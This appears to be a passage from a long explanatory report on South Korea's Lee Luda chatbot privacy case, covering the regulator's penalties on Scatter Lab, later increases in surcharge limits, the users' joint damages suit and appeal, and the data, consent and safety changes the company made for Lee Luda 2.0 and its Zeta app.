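Along with the penalties, the PIPC announced a personal information self-checklist for companies that develop or run AI services, and it offered them consulting visits.

A checklist could easily have caught some of Scatter Lab's failures, since someone only had to ask whether the apps had a minimum age or what happened to an account after the customer left. A checklist would have been less help in finding names in the chat text, and a company that wants to keep old data can ignore the question about accounts.

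### Too small, or too discouraging?

The penalty was only about 1.6% of the $5.9 million that Scatter Lab had reportedly raised by then, though Yonhap called it "hefty".

The PIPC has charged large technology companies far more. According to Legal 500, it imposed surcharges of 6.66 billion won on Facebook and Netflix in August 2021, 120 times Scatter Lab's. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC issues 100B KRW in big tech fines* reports later penalties of 69.2 billion won for Google and 30.8 billion won for Meta over consent. The gap is narrower per person. The Korea Times' *TikTok fined $7 mil. for unlawful collection of user data for ads* (2026) puts the number of affected users at 9.45 million, so the penalty was about 1,090 won per user, roughly six times the figure for Scatter Lab.

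The best argument that Scatter Lab paid too little is that the messages were worth much more to it than the penalty. Paying people just one won per sentence for the 9.4 billion sentences would have cost the company 9.4 billion won, 91 times the penalty. A company that expects to pay so little may use the data first and deal with the regulator afterwards.

Published criticism has focused more on the legal limits on penalties than on this particular sum. 동아일보's *개인정보 유출되면 최대 매출 10% 과징금…개정法 9월 시행* (2026) reports complaints that even a surcharge of 3% of turnover did too little to deter large data leaks. Yoon was already defending higher penalties a month before he announced the decision. Jo's *Personal Information Protection Commission Chair* reports him saying that they would reflect practice abroad and target deliberate and repeated violations, not simple mistakes.

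In the PIPC's defence, a surcharge based on turnover will always be small for a company that sells little. Scatter Lab also lost a popular product, promised to discard its model and faced claims for damages, which together probably cost it more than the 103.3 million won penalty. But the turnover limit does not explain why the administrative fines were low, and it seems the PIPC could have set them higher.

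AI companies had the opposite worry. Two weeks after the decision, Shin & Kim described rising tension in the industry and predicted considerable regulatory risk for companies that use free text, speech or images. Park thought the decision would significantly burden businesses that need large amounts of training data. The uncertainty mattered more to them than the size of the penalty, because a company might spend two years on a product and only then learn that its consent clause or filter was inadequate.

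Park considered whether a "regulatory sandbox" could help. South Korea introduced this scheme in 2019 to exempt new products from certain rules for a limited time. Public bodies had already used it to send electronic notices without asking each person's consent to convert their resident registration number into another identifier. But Park concluded that the sandbox was a poor fit for rules that protect people's rights over their own data, and that lawmakers should define fair uses of data instead.

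Fears that the decision would stop companies from developing AI seem exaggerated. The PIPC did not ban training on conversations, and the failures in the apps would have been unlawful without any AI. An online bookshop that kept former customers' records would break the same rule. Scatter Lab later relaunched the chatbot and attracted more investment, but one company's recovery is limited evidence, because a start-up that quietly dropped a similar project would not have made the news.

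### Higher limits since 2021

The 2023 amendment combined PIPA's separate surcharge rules in a new Article 64-2, according to Chambers' *Second Major Amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act*. In a translation published by the compliance company Prighter, the article limits the surcharge to 3% of total sales, not just sales connected with the violation. If there are no sales, the limit is 2 billion won, five times the old figure. The article expressly covers the use of data beyond its original purpose and the data of children under 14.

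A further amendment came into force on 11 September 2026 (박, 2026, *과징금 세지고 CEO 책임 커진다…11일 개인정보보호법 새 체계 가동*). It raises the limit to 10% for repeated or serious violations and keeps it at 3% for others.

The table shows the effect on an imaginary company with a turnover of 10 billion won, of which 2 billion comes from the service that broke the law.

| Rules | Limit | Highest surcharge |
|---|---|---|
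| 2020 Act | 3% of connected turnover | 60 million won |
| 2023 amendment | 3% of total turnover | 300 million won |
| 2026 amendment, repeated or serious violations | 10% of total turnover | 1 billion won |

The actual difference may be smaller. According to ZDNet Korea's *송경희 개인정보위원장 "유출 3년 새 20배…사후 제재론 한계*, Song said that only domestic turnover counts and that a company can exclude any part it proves to be unrelated. If the imaginary company proved that 8 billion won was unrelated, its limit under the 2023 rule would fall back to 60 million won, and the main change would be that it had to produce the proof.

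Another change raises the maximum surcharge for fast-growing start-ups. Since 19 May 2026, the PIPC has based surcharges on the previous year's turnover or the three-year average, whichever is higher, according to Shin & Kim. A company with turnover of 1 billion, 2 billion and then 6 billion won over three years would previously have had a base of 3 billion. Its base is now 6 billion, which doubles the limit.

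### Would the 10% limit cover a case like Lee Luda?

Probably not for a first offence. ZDNet Korea's *개인정보보호 미흡땐 과징금 최대 매출 10%...9월11일 시행* gives three situations in which the higher limit applies:

- The company repeats a violation within three years, deliberately or through gross negligence.
- It harms at least 10 million people, deliberately or through gross negligence.
- It ignores a corrective order, and a data leak or similar incident results.

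Scatter Lab had 600,000 affected users. Even if their chat partners count, each user would have had to add almost 16 other people for the total to reach 10 million. TikTok's 9.45 million users would also have fallen short, but only slightly.

The first situation is more debatable, because the eight violations went on for months or years. But 김 describes it as repeating the same type of incident within three years, which suggests a new violation after an earlier one, rather than several that the PIPC finds in one investigation. The third situation would not apply either, since there is no report that Scatter Lab had ignored an earlier order.

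The ordinary 3% limit would therefore apply to a similar case today. A company that had invested in data protection could get a reduction of up to 40%, according to Money Today, though 동아일보 notes that deliberate or grossly negligent violations don't qualify. To get the reduction, a company in Scatter Lab's position would have to argue that it had honestly misunderstood what its customers agreed to. That would be harder to believe now than in 2021, because the regulator told companies in the Lee Luda decision that "new service development" was not enough.

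## What did the users win in court?

On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay between 100,000 and 400,000 won each to people whose messages it had used without valid consent. By the only published count, the court awarded 89 of the 246 plaintiffs a total of 25.5 million won (about $18,400). Scatter Lab appealed in July 2025, and no report of an appeal ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

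### From recruitment to judgment

Within days of the chatbot's suspension, the law firm Taelim began recruiting plaintiffs through Hwanan Saramdeul ("angry people"), an online platform for joint lawsuits. Kang reported that about 300 people would take part at first and that the firm would decide later whether to recruit more.

Taelim planned to ask a court to secure Scatter Lab's databases as evidence, then wait for the government's findings before claiming damages. Courts usually decide such requests within about a week, but Kang said the judge might hold a hearing because the case had few precedents. It is not publicly known whether the court granted the request.

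The users sued in April 2021, the same month the PIPC announced its penalties. There were 246 plaintiffs in the judgment, 40 fewer than had applied by 21 January 2021. Some applicants may have lost interest, and others may have lacked proof that they had used the apps.

### A joint suit, not a class action

English-language reports often call the case a class action. Examples include *South Korean AI developer ordered to compensate victims in privacy-breach class action* (Lee, 2025) and the Hogan Lovells case tracker. The Korean press also uses the equivalent term, *jipdan sosong*, loosely for any lawsuit with many plaintiffs.

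The Lee Luda case was a joint suit, in which each plaintiff brings a separate claim and the court hears them together. In an American class action for damages, by contrast, a few people usually sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds everyone who does not opt out. When the users sued, South Korea allowed class actions for damages only in securities cases. PIPA let certain consumer and civic groups sue to stop a violation, but not to win money for the people affected.

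The judgment therefore applies to about 250 of the 600,000 users. The others would have to bring their own claims, and most are probably too late. Under South Korea's Civil Act, a claim for an unlawful act generally expires three years after the victim learns of the harm and who caused it. A customer who read about the leaks in January 2021 and waited for the court to rule would have run out of time around January 2024, about 17 months before the judgment. A chat partner who never learned of the upload might have longer, because the other limit is ten years from the act.

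### What the court decided

The judges agreed with the PIPC about consent. They found that Scatter Lab "did not provide these victims with a clear explanation of consent requirements" and had not obtained real consent, the Korea JoongAng Daily reported. They also rejected the company's defence that it had used pseudonymised data for scientific research.

The newspaper gives the number of people at each level of award:

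| Information affected | People | Award each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 26 | 100,000 won | 2.6 million won |
| Sensitive information | 23 | 300,000 won | 6.9 million won |
| Both | 40 | 400,000 won | 16 million won |
| **All awards** | **89** | | **25.5 million won** |

Other reports confirm the amounts but not the numbers of people. The total also leaves out any interest and legal costs.

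The second row looks odd because sensitive information is a kind of personal information. The court probably treated ordinary and sensitive details as separate harms, since the awards for each add up exactly to the award for both. A woman might receive 100,000 won for messages that gave her name and workplace, and another 300,000 won for messages about her sex life.

Ha Jung-rim, the Taelim lawyer who represented the users, considered this distinction important. She also said the judgment was the first in South Korea to order an AI developer to pay damages for using personal data in machine learning without explicit consent.

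### The other 157 plaintiffs

The three groups do not include 157 of the plaintiffs. These plaintiffs most likely received nothing, which would fit the description of the judgment as a partial victory, but no published account explains why. Alternatively, the newspaper may have left out a group.

At the rate found in the GitHub files, an average user's upload would have contained about 240 given names, so a lack of personal information in these users' messages seems an unlikely reason.

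The court may instead have compensated only people whose details had reached outsiders. The Korea JoongAng Daily gives this some support, because it describes the winners' information as "exposed" or "leaked". But very few plaintiffs could have relied on the GitHub files, which came from only 100 chat sessions. If Scatter Lab had chosen those sessions at random from 600,000 users, the chance that even one belonged to any of the 246 plaintiffs would be about 4%. Dozens of people would also have had difficulty showing that the bot had sent their particular sentences to someone.

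The court therefore probably compensated people because Scatter Lab had used their messages without consent, whether or not an outsider had read them. If so, the most plausible explanation for the 157 is that they could not prove Scatter Lab had used their messages, or could not show which personal details those messages contained.

### How a plaintiff could prove the use

Having installed Science of Love did little to prove that Scatter Lab had used a person's messages. The company used messages from 600,000 people, far fewer than the number of times the app was downloaded, and the court found that it had used only portions of those people's data.

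Suppose Yuna uploaded chats with her boyfriend in 2018. A payment receipt or an old report from the app would show that she was a customer. To prove that Scatter Lab used her messages, she would need the company's records, or a search of its training data for sentences from her own copy of the chat. To claim the higher award, she would also have to identify messages that revealed details of her health or sex life.

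Proving that Yuna's words had also been in the response database would be harder. If she was in her twenties and wrote half of an average upload, she would probably have supplied more than 80 sentences out of the database's 100 million, and her boyfriend none.

Korean courts and plaintiffs still disagree over how much each person must prove. 김 (2026), in *'2500명' 롯데카드 집단소송 2차 변론기일…재판부 “어떤 정보가 유출됐는지 입증해야”*, reports a hearing on 20 August 2026 in a suit against Lotte Card, a credit card company that leaked data on 2.97 million people. About 2,500 customers are seeking 500,000 won each. The judges told them to prove exactly what information had leaked about each person. The customers' lawyers replied that Lotte Card could easily check its own system, but the company's lawyers insisted that the customers had to provide the proof.

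The judges had good reason to ask, because customers had lost different information. About 280,000 lost their card number, security code and two digits of their password, among other details, while the rest lost less. The court recommended that customers give the details to their own lawyers to avoid spreading the information further.

That would be less comfortable for someone like Yuna than for a card customer, who can submit a list of the items that leaked. Yuna might have to show lawyers and judges the intimate messages she wanted to keep private. Some plaintiffs may have preferred to give up the money.

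### Why it took four years

The court ruled four years and two months after the users sued. The reports don't explain the delay, but waiting for the PIPC can't have caused it, because the PIPC finished its investigation in the month the suit began. In the Lotte Card case, by contrast, the second hearing came five months after the first because the company had asked to wait for the government's findings.

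The number of individual claims probably accounts for much of the time the case took. The judges had to decide what Scatter Lab had done with each of 246 people's messages and which messages were sensitive. They also had to rule on the research exception, which was less than a year old when the case began. The dog farm owners' case reached its first judgment in about a year, but it involved only 20 owners and a single disputed list.

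### The award beside the penalty

The users' awards totaled 25.5 million won, an average of about 287,000 won each. The total was about a quarter of the PIPC's penalty of 103.3 million won, but none of the penalty went to the users.

The sum is small for a lawsuit of that length. Even if the users' lawyers had kept all of it, they would have earned about 510,000 won (about $370) a month between the filing and the judgment.

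If all 600,000 users had sued and won 100,000 won each, the lowest award, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won (about $43 million). That is about 580 times the regulator's penalty and more than the $34 million the company says it has raised from investors. Facing a joint suit rather than a class action therefore probably protected Scatter Lab more than any of its arguments about consent did.

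### The usual 100,000 won

The lowest award matches what Korean courts commonly give victims of large data leaks. Asia Today lists the same amount in cases against three credit card companies over 2014 leaks and against the online shop Interpark over a 2016 leak.

In a more recent case, a hacker stole the names, phone numbers and other details of about 3.06 million people from the travel agency Modetour in June 2024. A court awarded the plaintiff 100,000 won in August 2025, and an appeal court upheld that amount in May 2026. The appeal judges took into account that the information was not closely connected with private life or credit, and that the company had notified people and improved its security.

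The plaintiff argued that courts settled on this figure about 15 years ago, and that it is now too low given inflation and the rise in phone scams. Asia Today adds that court fees and a lawyer can use up most of 100,000 won, so many victims have little reason to sue. Victims can share these costs in a joint suit, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

The Lee Luda plaintiffs who proved that sensitive information was involved won three or four times the usual amount. The difference is consistent with the reasoning in the Modetour case, because messages about a couple's sex life are very closely connected with private life.

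The dog farm case is a closer comparison in one way, because the defendants shared the information deliberately. The owners still received only 100,000 won each. According to 안, the appeal judges considered that the former legislator had not sought financial gain and that the defendants were trying to prevent animal cruelty. Scatter Lab could not rely on either point, because it used the messages to build a commercial product.

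### The Supreme Court ruling of December 2025

Six months after the Lee Luda judgment, the Supreme Court clarified when a company can avoid paying for a data leak. Its judgment in case 2023Da311184, 대법원 (2025), explains the two ways of claiming damages under PIPA.

Article 39 covers any violation of the Act, but the plaintiff must have suffered harm. Article 39-2 provides statutory damages of up to 3 million won when personal information is lost, stolen, leaked, forged, altered or damaged, and the plaintiff has to prove only that one of these things happened. Under both articles, the company must pay unless it proves that it acted without intent or negligence.

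The case concerned Happy Campus, a website where people buy and sell study materials and other documents. In September 2021 a hacker took data on 403,298 members. One member, whose email address and encrypted password were taken, claimed 300,000 won. 곽 reported that the member feared spam and phone scams.

The Supreme Court held on 4 December 2025 that a company can avoid statutory damages by proving that the plaintiff suffered no mental harm serious enough to deserve compensation. Happy Campus, the hacked company in that case, succeeded because the password was unreadable, the email address did not identify the member by itself, and there was no evidence of extra spam more than two years later. The company had also reported the hack and told members to change their passwords.

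The judges warned lower courts not to apply this defence so generously that statutory damages become meaningless. Courts must consider the circumstances of each case, including what leaked, who could read it and how the company behaved.

### Does the ruling help Scatter Lab?

It probably helps only a little. The table compares the two cases on the main factors that the Supreme Court listed.

| Factor | Happy Campus | Scatter Lab |
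|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | An email address and an encrypted password | Private messages, some about sex life |
| Risk of identifying someone | Low without other information | High if an acquaintance read the messages |
| Access by outsiders | A hacker, who could hardly have read the password | Chatbot users and visitors to GitHub, for some messages |
| Company's conduct | No intent or gross negligence | Deliberate use of the messages |
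| Response | Notified members and the authorities | Suspended the bot and made the GitHub page private |

Scatter Lab does much worse on the first four. Happy Campus was the victim of a crime, whereas nobody stole the KakaoTalk messages from Scatter Lab. The company used them deliberately, though it can say that it misunderstood what its customers had agreed to.

The ruling may not apply to most of the claims, because it concerns statutory damages for leaks. A company that trains a model on messages internally has misused them but not necessarily leaked them, and Article 39 fits that conduct better. Published reports do not identify which article the Seoul Eastern District Court used, though its finding on consent also suggests it used Article 39.

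On that route, the users have to show harm themselves instead of leaving the company to disprove it. Scatter Lab's best chance is therefore against people whose messages only trained the language model. It could argue that no stranger read what they wrote, so they suffered no more than the Happy Campus member did. The users could answer that losing control over intimate conversations is distressing even if no stranger reads them. This answer is fairly strong for someone who wrote about sex or illness, but weaker for someone in the 100,000 won group whose messages revealed little more than a name.

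### The appeal

Lee (2025) reported Scatter Lab's appeal on 15 July in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. The company's grounds are not public. Hogan Lovells still listed the case as under appeal in April 2026.

The lack of news is not unusual. The Modetour appeal took about nine months, but the dog farm appeal took about two years with far fewer plaintiffs than this case.

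The only reported appeal is Scatter Lab's. Korean appeal courts normally review only the parts of a judgment that someone has challenged. If the other 157 plaintiffs lost and did not appeal, they will get nothing even if the court upholds every award to the 89 plaintiffs who won.

Kim Borami, the data protection lawyer, told the Korea JoongAng Daily that processing sensitive data without consent could lead to criminal penalties. But the users' claims do not depend on a prosecution. In the dog farm case, the police dismissed the criminal complaint in December 2023, and two courts still awarded damages.

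## What did Scatter Lab change for Lee Luda 2.0?

Scatter Lab rebuilt the chatbot to compose its own replies instead of sending people's old messages, and opened Lee Luda 2.0 to the public on 27 October 2022. It also asked Science of Love customers for new consent, pseudonymised the training data, barred children under 14 and added a system to detect abusive conversations. Having the chatbot compose its replies removed the most direct risk, that a stranger would receive someone's private sentence word for word. Most of the evidence for the other changes comes from the company, and none of the measures it described gave customers' chat partners a say in how their messages were used.

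### From pilot to public launch

According to The Korea Times (2021), Scatter Lab promised in January 2021 to start from scratch but had not decided whether to keep the Lee Luda character. By August it was rebuilding the same character. In the interview *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, the chief executive explained that many users had written to the company after the shutdown. One said the bot had wished them a happy birthday when even their parents had not.

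The new version was in pilot operation by 8 June 2022 (Cha, *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*) and in open beta, a public test, by 26 August (Cha, *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'... AI Companies and Government Gather to Discuss*). It officially launched 21 months after the suspension. Scatter Lab moved the bot from Facebook Messenger to its own platform, Nutty, called "Naughty" in the English version of Lee's report.

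From 4 to 23 October, Scatter Lab ran a split test, giving different versions of the bot to different groups of users. Weekly conversation per user was about 40% higher with the new model than with the previous one, presumably the one in the beta, and the share of users who had more than 300 conversations on their first day was 67% higher. These figures measure how much people liked the bot, but they don't measure its safety.

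Scatter Lab reported that 99.56% of replies were safe, against a target of 99%. It sampled replies at random, but Lee does not say how many it sampled or who judged them. One unsafe reply in a sample of 227 would give the same percentage, and the true share of unsafe replies could then be as high as 2%. Scatter Lab would have needed to check about a thousand replies to be confident that it had met its target.

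Even if the figure is exact, a user who received 300 replies in a day would see about one unsafe reply on average. "Safe" probably meant free of abuse and prejudice, so the test is weak evidence about leaks of personal information.

### New consent from Science of Love customers

By August 2021, after the PIPC had rejected the phrase "new service development", Scatter Lab had updated the terms of Science of Love. The chief executive said it was asking users again for consent to collect their conversations and use them as data.

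Asking customers for consent again was clearly better than counting each login as consent. Whether the new consent met the PIPC's standard depends on two details that are not in the interview: whether the request mentioned a chatbot, and whether customers could refuse and still get their report. Customers who agree to the use of their conversations "as data" learn little more about that use than those who agreed to "new service development".

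The scope of the consent also matters because Scatter Lab soon had other products. In September 2023 it opened PingPong Studio, a platform where other companies can build chatbots with its language model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*. If that model was trained on couples' chats, consent to their use for Lee Luda, a friendly chatbot, would not obviously cover their use for a telephone company's assistant.

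Scatter Lab sent the new consent request only to its customers. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* criticises the first Lee Luda because the company had the consent of only one person in each conversation, and the same objection applies to the second. Scatter Lab would have needed another legal basis for using messages from the customers' chat partners. The research exception was the obvious candidate, but a court later rejected that defence for the first version.

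### What happened to the old messages?

Scatter Lab said it had erased the data behind the first chatbot, but it did not promise to erase the chats stored in the two apps. Its statements covered four things:

| Data | What Scatter Lab said |
|---|---|
| Response database | It would discard this after the investigation (January 2021), and had erased it (August 2021) |
| Trained conversation model | It would discard this after the investigation (January 2021) |
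| Conversations collected to develop the bot | It had erased these (August 2021) |
| Original chats in Science of Love and Text At | It would delete these for customers who asked (January 2021) |

In November 2023 The Asia Business Daily reported that the company had discarded all its previous training data and trained the new bot on new data. The new data could still include old messages. For example, if a man uploaded a chat to Science of Love in 2018 and accepted the updated terms in 2021, Scatter Lab could erase its old training set and then copy the same chat from the app into a new one without contradicting any of its statements.

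The request for fresh consent makes this fairly likely, although the new terms would also have covered later uploads.

Asia Economy reported in January 2021 that the apps' data "will no longer be utilized in future deep learning conversation models". This probably refers only to the data of customers who ask for deletion, because the sentence directly before it is about them. If it was a promise about everyone's data, Scatter Lab could not have reused the old chats without breaking it, except where customers had since agreed.

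Erasing the data also put the people suing the company at a disadvantage, as they had feared. Unless Scatter Lab had kept a copy of the data or a list of the accounts for the court, the plaintiffs could no longer search the training data for their own sentences. This may be one reason 157 of them apparently won nothing.

### The objection to using the apps' chats again

In an August 2021 interview, journalists suggested to Scatter Lab's chief executive that people could still feel the data were their personal information, even if the company used them legally. He agreed and said strict filtering would not be enough if users could not accept it, so the new Lee Luda would say only sentences that were not in its database.

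This should reassure users who fear that a stranger will read their messages, but it does little for those who don't want a company to build a product from their relationships at all. In January 2021, many Science of Love users had demanded that Scatter Lab destroy the data rather than hide it better. Users who felt this way could refuse the new terms or ask for deletion, but a partner who didn't know that the chat had been uploaded could do neither.

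### An age limit

Scatter Lab had set no minimum age before the PIPC's decision, but it now says it excludes children under 14. Its in-house lawyer, Ha Joo-young, confirmed the ban when discussing Zeta, the company's later story app (Moon, 2025, *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*).

A ban on users under 14 solves the legal problem only if the company can identify them, and Ha did not describe how it checks ages. Apple and Google both rate Zeta as suitable from age 12, so 12- and 13-year-olds can find it in the app stores. A sign-up form that only asks for a date of birth would not stop children who enter a false one.

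### Pseudonymised training data

Scatter Lab had left personal details in the first model's training text. For the new version, it pseudonymised such details, according to Lee. The chief executive said the process was stricter than the government suggested and that outside experts regularly evaluated it. Ha also told Moon that the company had built new anonymisation processes and brought in outside experts.

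The Asia Business Daily reported that the new data carried no specific gender or age information either. Scatter Lab wanted to reduce bias, but the change should also have helped protect privacy, since labels like those in the GitHub files make speakers easier to recognise.

Neither the chief executive nor Ha named the experts or said how many personal details the filter still missed. The company's assurances also warrant caution. In the August 2021 interview, about three months after the PIPC published its findings on the training data, the chief executive said that Scatter Lab had de-identified the first bot's database "very strictly" by removing all letters and numbers. He may have meant only the response database, but the company had already admitted that its filter missed some names.

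He also said that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics", presumably meaning that someone had blurred parts of them. That would help explain the unlikely reports of full account numbers, but by his count one screenshot was still genuine.

### Replies that nobody had typed

In August 2021, the chief executive described a replacement for the response database. The bot would learn the structure of a sentence and change its content. For example, if it had learned "I'm still doing this", it would say "I'm working hard".

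Rewording messages would not protect people well on its own. If a woman wrote "I'm out of the rowing team until summer because of my kidneys", the bot might say "My kidneys are bad, so no rowing for me until summer". Her teammates would still recognise her, even though nobody typed that exact sentence. The chief executive said the bot only took "a hint" from the database, but in his own example the new sentence keeps much of the original's meaning.

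The version that Scatter Lab launched in October 2022 used a model called Luda Gen 1, which generated each reply in real time from the context of the conversation. Sentences generated this way usually combine patterns from a very large number of chats, so they normally aren't any one person's words.

Lee reports that Scatter Lab "fundamentally blocks" sentences written by humans. This makes sense as a description of the method, because the bot no longer had a list of human sentences to choose from. It can't be literally true of every sentence, since any natural chatbot says things like "Good night", which millions of people have typed.

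### The risk of memorised text

A generative model can still reproduce a private sentence that it memorised during training. The risk is higher for text that appears many times. For example, if a woman sends her boyfriend the same delivery address every Friday, the training data may contain dozens of copies.

The probability that a model produces a sentence is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each successive word or part of a word. Suppose the message with her address has 12 such pieces. If the model gives each piece a probability of 0.3, the chance of producing the whole message is 0.3^12, or about one in 1.9 million. If it has memorised the message and gives each piece a probability of 0.95, the chance is 0.95^12, or about 54%. These probabilities apply only once the conversation has reached a point where the address might come up, but a user could lead it there by asking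 "Where should I send the food?"

Scatter Lab's main protection was pseudonymising the training text. If the software replaced an address before training, the model could memorise only the replacement. But the model could still produce any address the software missed, and engineers would then have to block it in the output or retrain the model.

A company can test for this by planting invented details in the training text, such as a false account number, and trying to make the model repeat them. It can also compare the bot's replies with the training text and block any reply that contains a long match, which would catch exact copies but not the reworded message about the rowing team. Lee's report on the launch mentions neither measure. A test with planted details would be much better evidence about privacy than the 99.56% figure.

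### Detecting abusive conversations

Before the first launch, Scatter Lab ran a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people and banned the offensive keywords it found in their conversations. The chief executive said this was not enough because the 820,000 people who later talked to the bot found many more ways to provoke it.

Lee Luda 2.0 used a model to detect sexual content, aggression and prejudice in users' messages. The bot then avoided the subject or gave a prepared reply. If a user attacked a minority, for example, it might answer "Isn't that a prejudice?" Scatter Lab also introduced penalties for abusive users. For the training data, it had three people judge whether a sentence was discriminatory, because the same words can be harmless in one conversation and offensive in another.

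### The ethics checklist

Scatter Lab published ethical guidelines in early 2022 and replaced them that August with its *AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist*, according to Oh. It wrote the checklist with the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a government research body, and with academics, lawyers and civic organisations. The checklist follows the ten requirements of South Korea's national AI ethics guidelines, which include privacy protection, data management and accountability.

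Outsiders' involvement gave the checklist more weight than a company press release, but it was still voluntary. Cha reported that the science ministry planned to publish model checklists that more companies could use for chatbots and other kinds of AI. In September 2023 the internet industry's self-regulation body, KISO (2023), announced chatbot guidelines that were also voluntary for its members. Scatter Lab sat on KISO's technology committee alongside Naver and Kakao, South Korea's two largest internet companies.

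Oh argues that the checklist treated the controversy as an engineering problem. Her main concern is gender, because Scatter Lab improved its data handling without reconsidering why the bot was a young woman. The criticism also has some force for privacy, since a filter that removes more names would still leave open whether a company should use couples' conversations at all.

### What Scatter Lab does with Zeta users' chats

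Scatter Lab's main service is now Zeta, where people create fictional characters and act out stories with them. It opened in April 2024 and passed a million users within six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Zeta' with AI Character Conversations Reaches 1 Million Users*. By September 2026 it had 1.54 million monthly users, 58.1% of them teenagers, and had drawn complaints about content harmful to minors, Korea JoongAng Daily reported.

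Zeta gives the company a new source of conversations. Moon reported that its language model, Spotwrite-1, learns from users' feedback. The app often shows two possible replies and asks the user to pick one, and Scatter Lab uses the choice to train the model towards replies that people find more engaging. To learn why one reply was better, the model also needs the preceding conversation, which may reveal a great deal more about someone than the choice itself does.

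Zeta keeps users' chats until they delete their accounts and uses the chats to improve its algorithms, according to HeadTopics' *캐릭터AI 파산자산 경매, 2100만 계정 대화기록 매각 승인*, which summarizes a report in the newspaper Kyunghyang. Lawmakers have dropped PIPA's special rule on inactive users, so a teenager who stops using the app without deleting their account could leave years of conversations behind.

Scatter Lab has a better legal argument for using Zeta chats than it had for using the KakaoTalk messages. Zeta's users know they are writing to the company's software, and using their chats to improve its replies is close to why they wrote them. Each chat also has only one human participant, whereas the KakaoTalk conversations included people who had never seen the company's terms.

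Some problems remain. Users may write about friends and relatives, and a user's own messages may contain information about health or sex life, for which PIPA requires separate consent. Role-play makes such information hard to recognise. When a user writes "I haven't eaten for three days", Scatter Lab can't easily tell whether the character is hungry or the user is ill.

Keeping the chats also means another company could acquire them. According to HeadTopics, an American court handling the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a similar service, approved a minimum bid of $10 million for assets that included the chat records of more than 21 million accounts. About 40 state attorneys general asked the court to block the sale.

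In South Korea, a company that sells or merges its business can pass on identifiable chat logs without new consent, but it must first tell users and explain how they can refuse. The law also limits how the buyer may use the logs. There is no sign that Scatter Lab plans such a sale. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, argued in the same report that companies should treat personal data as something they rent, and that the data should be deleted automatically if a company goes bankrupt.

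### The PIPC's work on generative AI privacy policies

On 4 March 2026, Scatter Lab and ten other companies met the PIPC in Seoul to discuss how generative AI services should write their privacy policies. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Naver and Kakao also attended, ZDNet Korea (2026) reported.

The PIPC has scored the privacy policies of major services since 2024. The average rose from 57.9 points that year to 71 in 2025, and the regulator credited its manuals and briefings. The comparison is rough because the PIPC assessed mostly different industries each year, including online shops and hospitals in 2024 and connected cars and generative AI in 2025.

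Generative AI services did relatively badly. Some described the information they processed in sweeping terms, failed to give a specific legal basis or were vague about how long they kept data. Others passed information to unnamed "partners". Some mobile apps made people log in before they could read the policy, and some policies were hard to follow because they read like translations. ZDNet Korea doesn't say which companies had which faults, so these findings are not evidence against Scatter Lab. However, Scatter Lab's phrase "new service development" had also been too sweeping five years earlier.

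The companies replied that their systems were complex and that local policies had to fit those of global headquarters. Scatter Lab is a Korean company, so it would hardly face the second difficulty. The companies agreed to explain more clearly whether they train on what users type, how long they keep it and how users can opt out. The PIPC planned to publish revised drafting guidelines in April 2026 and hold a briefing for companies.
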